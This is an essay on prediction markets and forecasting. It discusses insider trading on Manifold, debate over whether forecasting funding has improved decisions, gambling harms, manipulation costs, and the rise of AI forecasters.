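Insiders also have a reason to hide what they know, as a market on AI showed in May 2023. The Center for AI Safety was preparing a one-sentence statement, signed by the heads of the leading AI companies, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Ten days before its release, someone who knew about it opened a market on Manifold on whether another well-known statement on AI risk would appear by the end of the month. Other traders soon pushed the price from 50% down to 10%, and people who had seen the statement began to buy.

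Some of the insiders agreed not to buy above 55%, so that the price would stay low while they bought more. Insiders also filled the comments with jokes, and some users concluded that people were buying "yes" only for fun. One of the site's best forecasters was 95% sure that somebody had inside information. But he gave the statement a 55% chance of appearing in May, because he was unsure of the date, and he lost a lot of play money. The price was 59% just before the news broke. It reflected some knowledge, since outsiders had started at 10%, but people who were certain of the answer had deliberately held it down.

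Fear of insiders can also drive honest traders away, which makes the market thinner. Insiders can help only with questions that somebody can already answer. Staff at an AI company may know next month's release date, but nobody has secret information about whether AI will kill everyone.

### How to tell the difference

Researchers could separate attention from knowledge by collecting many markets like the one on LK-99. Suppose they found 100 in which the price passed 40% during a burst of publicity. If about 40 of the events happened, the prices were about right. If only 15 did, the prices were too high, since chance would rarely move the count by more than ten. To check that publicity was the cause, the researchers would also need 100 quiet markets at the same price, in case all prices near 40% are too high.

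*The Conversation Turns First* (2026) comes close to a test of this kind by using comments to predict when a price will reverse. Comments predicted reversals slightly better than trading data in markets lasting up to three weeks, but worse in longer markets. If bursts of discussion come before reversals, some of the earlier price moves were probably noise. But the study covered only 51 markets, and in another of its tests comments were barely better than chance.

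An experiment would be a stronger method. Manifold could choose markets at random, show them on its front page, and compare them with markets it didn't promote. If promotion made prices more accurate, attention would be bringing in knowledge. If it pushed prices towards "yes" and made them less accurate, the critics would be right, at least about Manifold.

These tests need questions that settle soon, and the main questions about AI don't. Another test can begin before anyone knows the answer. If a price moves only when traders learn something, its movements should reduce uncertainty. For a market that starts at probability *p* and now stands at *q*, the squared changes in price should on average add up to

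*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*).

Suppose a market on AGI by 2035 falls from 50% to 30% and returns to 50%, and does this four times. The squares of the eight moves add up to 8 × 0.2² = 0.32. But the formula gives zero, because the price ends where it started and traders are as uncertain as they were at the start. A single market could do this by chance, but if many did, traders would have to be reacting to something other than knowledge.

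The LK-99 market passes a rough version of this test. If its price went from 25% to 45%, then to 7% and finally to zero, the squared changes add up to 0.19, which matches the formula. Daily ups and downs, which these round figures leave out, would raise the total. Without knowing what the physicists were saying, even this notorious case of hype looks much like a market that received some good news and then some very bad news.

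The Metaculus forecasts of general AI are harder to defend. Their median moved from 2030 to 2033 and back, which is the sort of reversal this test is meant to detect, unless newcomers to the question caused it.

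## Has the practice improved anyone's decisions?

A forecast is worth paying for if it helps someone make a better decision. In April 2026 the LessWrong user mabramov, who had been Manifold's top-ranked forecaster for about a year, argued that forecasts hardly ever do. His post, *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, drew long replies from professional forecasters who tried to name decisions they had improved.

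### The case against more funding

He estimated that effective altruists had put close to $100 million into forecasting. Tens of millions went to the Forecasting Research Institute, and Metaculus still receives millions a year. He said that donors can save a child's life for about $5,000, so $100 million would save 20,000 children. He could point to children who are alive, hens that live outside cages and laws on AI that passed or nearly passed, but he knew of no important decision that a forecast had demonstrably improved.

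The total is rough. In the comments he also gave it as $125 million, and said he might add up the grants later. He had claimed that the Swift Centre, which sells forecasts to organisations, received millions in funding, but someone from the centre denied this and said most of its income comes from clients. The comparison would hold even if the total were much too high, since $50 million would still save 10,000 children.

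He thinks donors kept paying because forecasting has become part of the community's culture, like living in group houses. He sees it as a game in which clever people get to be right when others are wrong. A player who corrects a market on AI from 57% to 53% can feel that she has improved the world's knowledge, and he guesses that the community has spent thousands of person-years this way. He had been very good at the game, so he would gain status if people thought it useful. He also said his forecasting had not improved by the time he stopped.

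Coefficient Giving, a major funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, had already ended its Forecasting Fund when the post appeared. Its *Request for Proposals* for AI forecasting tools closed on 7 February 2026. On 25 February it announced that it was winding down the fund, which ended on 30 March. It still supports important forecasting projects through other funds, including one on AI, where they presumably compete with other ways of making AI safer. Its grantmakers also forecast how their own grants will turn out, to test and refine their judgment.

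### When does a probability change a decision?

Scott Alexander used to write that large prediction markets on world events would revolutionise society. By January 2026 such markets existed, but he wrote in Astral Codex Ten, "I don't feel revolutionized." He suggested three possible reasons. Journalists may not have started using the markets' forecasts. Traders gave Iran's supreme leader a 20% chance of losing power within the month, but articles about the protests against him left this out. Public debate may also have become slightly more sensible without anyone noticing. Or probabilities may not matter much, because an official would change her plans only a little if the chance rose from 20% to 40%.

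Some arithmetic shows how that could be true. Suppose an embassy can prepare for the leader's fall at a cost of $1 million, and that preparing will save $4 million if he does fall. Preparing is worthwhile at any probability *p* for which

*p* × 4 > 1, so *p* > 25%.

If preparing costs the embassy $1 million and would save it $4 million in the event of a crisis, it should prepare only when the probability of a crisis is above 25%. A rise in the forecast from 20% to 40% therefore changes the decision, and the embassy expects to gain 0.4 × $4 million − $1 million = $0.6 million by preparing. If preparing would save $20 million, the threshold is only 5%, and the embassy should prepare at either probability. A new forecast helps only people whose threshold lies between the old probability and the new one, so a player who moves a market from 57% to 53% helps only those with thresholds between those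 two numbers.

Markets can also save people time. One LessWrong reader finds it hard to judge a post that confidently predicts a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, so he looks up the market price and asks how much the post's author has staked. Many people may do this, and each gains a little. The benefit is real, but nobody has measured it, and people would still look up prices on Polymarket if donors stopped funding forecasting.

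### Decisions that people could name

When mabramov asked for specific decisions, someone who works on Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley run by the team behind LessWrong, gave the clearest answer. They used markets on nuclear war to set a threshold for evacuating the site and to decide how many emergency supplies and packed bags to keep there. They had also built a website to text subscribers if market odds of a nuclear launch rose above 90%.

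This is a good example because a market price directly triggers an action that someone chose in advance. But the plan will be useful only in a nuclear crisis, so there is no result to judge. For the 90% alarm, the market's speed matters more than its accuracy, since a long-range missile takes about half an hour to arrive. Accuracy does matter for the evacuation threshold, and the price there is probably too low because bettors can't collect after a general war. mabramov found the example interesting but didn't change his mind.

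Larger claims are harder to establish. One reader gave about a 70% chance that prediction markets had helped push Joe Biden out of the 2024 presidential race by making his weak position impossible to deny. Another had read a book about Biden's withdrawal, and in its account the main decision-makers followed the polls closely and seemed unaware of the markets. The first reader then lowered the estimate to 42%, but still suspected that junior staff and donors had been watching the odds.

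Another commenter credited markets with making the news media less overconfident, recalling outlets that gave Hillary Clinton a 99% chance in 2016. But the markets did little better that year. In October, one gave Clinton an 83% chance and another 91%, while Nate Silver's site gave her 68% just before the vote. The first market limited each user to $850 per question, so its failure is weak evidence about today's much larger markets. But pollsters also spent the months after the election correcting their methods, which would have made later forecasts more cautious even without prediction markets.

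Forecasting has helped some people find work. A lawyer in the thread said that without his Metaculus record he could never have become involved with Epoch AI, where he co-wrote a report on how quickly factories could produce robots. mabramov thought fewer than 25 unknown people had got jobs through their forecasting, and probably only five to ten. If that were all donors got for $100 million, they would have paid between $4 million and $20 million per person. He also suspected that most successful forecasters were talented people who would have done well anyway.

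### The published reply

A Manifold user answered *Forecasting is Way Overrated* in a separate post, excerpted in its comments, and argued that forecasting has roughly the right amount of funding. The user compares forecasting sites to Wikipedia, saying its benefits are plainly large even though no one can trace them to particular decisions. The user also estimates that forecasting has made the rationalist and effective altruist communities about 5% larger, and that a few dozen of the newcomers have pledged to give part of their income to charity. Early investors in Kalshi or Polymarket, the user adds, could have made a hundred times their money and given away the proceeds.

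The investment argument would apply equally to a successful casino. The comparison with Wikipedia is better, but Manifold's audience is tiny. mabramov calculated that its roughly $6 million of investment came to about $6,000 per daily user, which implies around 1,000 daily users. The reply also suggests that market prices helped the Democrats decide which House races to spend money on in 2024. If so, they could have helped the Republicans too, since the prices were public.

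According to the reply, surveys that forecast a high chance of disaster have also helped persuade politicians to take AI seriously. This influence improves decisions only if the forecasts are about right, and it makes them worse if AI is less dangerous than forecast.

*AI 2027*, the scenario that Alexander helped write, has the same difficulty. A forecaster in the thread thought that the American vice president had read it, and most market prices are unlikely to reach anyone that senior. One co-author was more excited about such work than about crowd forecasts, because its main value lies in new ways of thinking about a problem. mabramov expected its predictions to fail and make people who worry about AI look as if they had raised a false alarm. He offered to bet that robots would occupy less than 20% of the oceans by the end of 2032.

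### Confidential clients

Josh Rosenberg, who heads the Forecasting Research Institute, wrote the most detailed defence of forecasting, which he reposted as *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*. He said his institute had informed AI companies' policies on which safeguards they need as their models become more capable, and had advised senior American national security officials. He couldn't publish most of the details. mabramov offered to sign a non-disclosure agreement to see them and said they might change his mind.

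One of Rosenberg's cases can be traced publicly from the forecast to the funding. Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament expected AI to reach top scores on most existing tests within a few years, and the tournament found that progress on those tests explained little of the disagreement about AI's effects. This partly inspired Open Philanthropy to offer grants for better tests, and the grant announcement cites the tournament. But the foundation was already a keen supporter of forecasting, so the case doesn't show that forecasts can persuade anyone who wasn't already a supporter.

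Rosenberg thinks the fair comparison is with think tanks and data projects such as Our World in Data, which also have diffuse benefits. mabramov replied that the institute could still estimate how much money each changed decision was worth and how much its work had raised the chance of that decision. Suppose a government spends $500 million on protection against AI-assisted biological attacks, and a forecast leads it to move 10% of the money to measures that work 20% better. The improvement is worth $500 million × 0.1 × 0.2 = $10 million. If there was a 50% chance that officials would have made the change anyway, $5 million of that is attributable to the forecast. A handful of such cases could justify the institute's funding, so whether it is justified depends largely on the details of the confidential cases. A randomised trial would be better evidence, and at least one economist is planning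 one.

A forecast can also make a decision worse. Open Philanthropy paid superforecasters to consider AI, and they gave an AI winning Olympiad gold a much lower chance than Yudkowsky or Christiano did. Yudkowsky asked in the thread what had gone wrong. He thought the superforecasters had relied on comparisons with past cases and knew too little about AI to choose the right ones. He also worried that people could find superforecasters who shared their biases and defer to them. Rosenberg shares some of this disappointment, and his institute is still trying to learn whose AI forecasts to trust.

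### Why good forecasts go unused

Some defenders blame the way organisations make decisions. Google and other companies have run internal forecasting systems. According to one commenter, these tended to work well, but the companies ignored them or shut them down. Robin Hanson attributes this partly to the threat the systems pose to people in charge. He once wrote that if he had $1 million to spend, he would use it to get companies to adopt prediction markets. For example, a market could estimate how a company's share price would change if a particular person replaced the chief executive. If the company acted on the estimate and did well, shareholders in other companies might demand similar markets.

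Forecasting questions are often too broad to guide decisions. A research manager can do little with a probability that AGI will arrive by 2027. A probability that a particular project will succeed might help her, but forecasters would need information from inside her organisation to estimate it. The Swift Centre tries to work on these narrower questions. One of its staff said that it has advised AI companies and a British minister's team, and that donors have funded platforms and research but neglected this kind of work.

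Another problem is that a numerical forecast doesn't include the reasoning behind it. *The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting*, an EA Forum post, praises the institute's eight-week debate between sceptics and worried experts for listing the questions that divided them, but its author couldn't use the list to understand AI better. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have hired forecasters, and the post supposes that these forecasters had excellent discussions with the companies' own experts. Readers of the published results never see those discussions.

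Experts also have little reason to take part in these markets. In 1990 Hanson hoped that betting odds would change who gets respect in academic life, but today's sites pay in money, and an economist who knows which policies make countries richer can earn more elsewhere. Her winnings would have to come from other bettors, and the most profitable opponents, ignorant bettors, would rather bet on sport. A pundit can keep his audience without betting. More experts might join if a university ran subsidised contests between named scholars on the effects of policies, with professional honour for the winners. Such contests would also attract people who bet to be noticed, so the organisers would need to ask each person for many forecasts instead of one dramatic wager.

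### Regrets about gambling

Alexander regrets his part in the growth of prediction markets because most of the money on them is now gambling. "Insofar as my advocacy helped make this possible, I am bad," he wrote in Astral Codex Ten. In his defence, he said that in 2021 nobody could have expected a government to keep limiting ordinary sports betting while letting prediction markets offer it without limits. He thinks regulation helps explain why Kalshi depends on sport more than Polymarket does. American regulators don't mind bets on sport but dislike bets on wars, and Polymarket has mostly operated offshore, beyond their reach.

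A forecaster in the April discussion thought the harm from bankruptcies and domestic violence linked to gambling might be as large as all the benefits of prediction markets. The forecaster also objected to mabramov's title, because an activity can do more harm than good without being useless. Others described harms outside gamblers' homes. The journalist Emanuel Fabian received death threats over his accurate report of a missile attack, because the report went against some Polymarket bettors. Investigators looked into whether someone had tampered with an airport thermometer used to settle a bet.

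The danger grows with the amount at stake, because people can profit from a large enough market by making an event happen or lying about whether it did. Rationalists wanted bigger markets so that knowledgeable people would have a reason to take part, but the same money also attracts people who can tamper with the measurement that settles a bet, such as a thermometer reading.

### Tying money to forecasts

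Nuño Sempere, who once offered to judge bets on the EA Forum, agrees that foresight is wasted if nobody acts on it. In *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience*, he suggests that donors commit money in advance. For example, they could promise $100 million for defence if an AI-enabled cyberattack causes more than $1 billion of damage. Even donors who think this will never happen can sign, since they don't expect to pay. The promise could instead take effect when a trusted forecast of such an attack reaches, say, 5%, so that the money arrives while it can still prevent some of the damage.

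To provide the forecasts, Sempere imagines 100 questions about AI on Polymarket with $1 million of liquidity each. This could make the forecasts worth manipulating. Take the usual version of Hanson's automated market maker, opened at 50% by a sponsor who can lose at most *S*. Pushing the price up from *p* to *q* costs

(*S* / ln 2) × ln((1 − *p*) / (1 − *q*)).

With *S* = $1 million, moving the price from 3% to 5% costs only about $30,000. Polymarket works differently, and other traders would soon push the price back. But an organisation hoping for a share of the $100 million needs the price to reach 5% only once. Donors could prevent this by using the average price over a month, but they would then respond more slowly.

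Sempere prefers smaller grants to forecasting organisations, which he thinks would achieve more for less money. He runs one, Sentinel, which searches news and social media each week for signs of large catastrophes. He admits that he hadn't considered a revolt possible before the Russian mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin sent his troops towards Moscow in 2023, and that he then didn't expect Prigozhin to turn back. The most serious threat from AI may likewise be one that no one has written a question about, so he wants donors to pay for general emergency response as well.

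He also warns that a campaign could use forecasts as propaganda by choosing sympathetic forecasters and leading questions.

### A view from outside

Some scholars think forecasting already helps to spread the community's beliefs. In a 2024 study of the people who work on AI safety, Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues treat it as one of four practices that sustain a shared culture. Their argument is about how the community produces and spreads its ideas, so it doesn't depend on whether the forecasts come true.

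Ahmed explained her motives in an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving large sums to effective altruist causes, and she wanted to see how the money would affect a group that was already close-knit and well placed to influence others. Some computer science professors took grants without asking about the ideas behind them. She also met people wearing effective altruist merchandise who said they disagreed with some of the ideas but liked the community. Bankman-Fried's company soon collapsed, but the community kept growing.

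Ahmed and mabramov both see forecasting as a cultural habit, but mabramov thinks it changes very little, while Ahmed thinks the community it helps to sustain has had extraordinary success in shaping media coverage and policy. Rosenberg's defence of forecasting gives Ahmed some support, since he says that forecasts of when AGI will arrive have had major effects on people's career choices. Those are probably the decisions that forecasting has changed most. Nobody can yet say whether it has improved them, because that depends on when AGI arrives and how dangerous it is.

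The study got little attention from the people it described. When someone shared its abstract on LessWrong, the replies were about how hard it was to read. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, answers the charge of insularity by noting that the community includes lawyers, biologists and AI developers from many countries, but people in different jobs could still share the same assumptions about AI. Frazier also notes that a widely publicised open letter calling for a pause in AI development did nothing to slow it, which suggests that the community's influence was limited.

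*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) takes the criticism more seriously. It accepts that a community that relies heavily on trust and reputation may come to think alike, and proposes a code under which researchers publish their materials and document their claims so that outsiders can challenge them. Scored forecasts already allow such challenges on short-term questions. Forecasters have also produced results that are awkward for the community that pays them. Superforecasters, for example, put the risk of extinction from AI at about an eighth of the experts' estimate. Few people worried about AI seem to have adopted the lower number, and they had some reason not to, since the superforecasters' Olympiad forecast was further off than the experts'.

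### AI forecasters

In early 2024, ordinary language models could beat some unskilled people in forecasting tournaments but did worse than a simple average of everyone's forecasts. *Mantic Monday 3/11/24* (2024) reports that in a contest Alexander ran, the average did better than about 95% of the participants. Two years later, Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the best AI systems had caught up with top human forecasters. He uses results from Metaculus, which compares AI systems with its combined user forecast and with a group of professionals. Progress looked a little slower on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test. In April 2026, Rosenberg expected AI to match top humans on that test in about a year if the trend continued.

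AI forecasters could remove several obstacles to using forecasts. Rosenberg thinks they may soon make good forecasts over a hundred times cheaper and faster. An official could ask about the exact choice in front of her, upload confidential documents and read a detailed explanation of the answer. *The near term potential of AI forecasting for public*, a LessWrong post, argues that accurate forecasts have had almost no impact so far because they concern unimportant questions. To change minds, a forecast has to be prominent and come with reasoning good enough to convince people who have staked their careers or identities on the opposite view. An AI system can build a long record quickly, which should help. mabramov concludes instead that if AI will soon produce the forecasts, donors can stop paying people to do it and wait.

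A good record on short-term questions doesn't show that an AI system can predict a policy's effects, which are what Rosenberg's clients most want to know. A forecaster might estimate the chance of a disaster if a law passes and the chance if it fails. Researchers can score only one of these forecasts, because the law can't both pass and fail. But AI systems can answer thousands of such questions, so researchers could still score many of their forecasts.

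Even perfectly accurate answers can mislead. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of showing clear warning signs, and a safety law halves the risk of disaster whether or not they appear. The government is much more likely to pass the law if it sees the signs.

| | Chance that the law passes | Risk with the law | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning signs | 80% | 5% | 10% |
| No warning signs | 10% | 0.5% | 1% |
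| Overall | 24% | 3.5% | 1.5% |

A perfect forecaster would report a 3.5% risk of disaster if the law passes and 1.5% if it doesn't, because the law usually passes when the situation is already dangerous. An official who compared the two numbers would think that the law more than doubles the risk. To advise her, the forecaster has to estimate how much the law itself would change the risk. Researchers could test that estimate if a government passed laws at random, but no government will do that.

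Skill at forecasting distant events is as hard to test in AI systems as in human superforecasters. No AI system has a record of forecasts made fifteen years ahead, and by the time one does, the most important questions about AI will probably have answers. Until then, people have to guess whether skill at predicting next month's news carries over to predicting the arrival of superintelligence.

People will probably have less reason to bet on short-term questions. If Ann and Ben both trust an AI system's 55% estimate for a rocket launch, they have nothing to bet about unless one of them has information the system lacks. They can still disagree about whether AI will transform the economy by 2033 or kill everyone by 2050, because no forecaster has earned their trust on those questions. Someone who fears that AI systems will deceive people also has little reason to accept an AI system's estimate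 of that danger.
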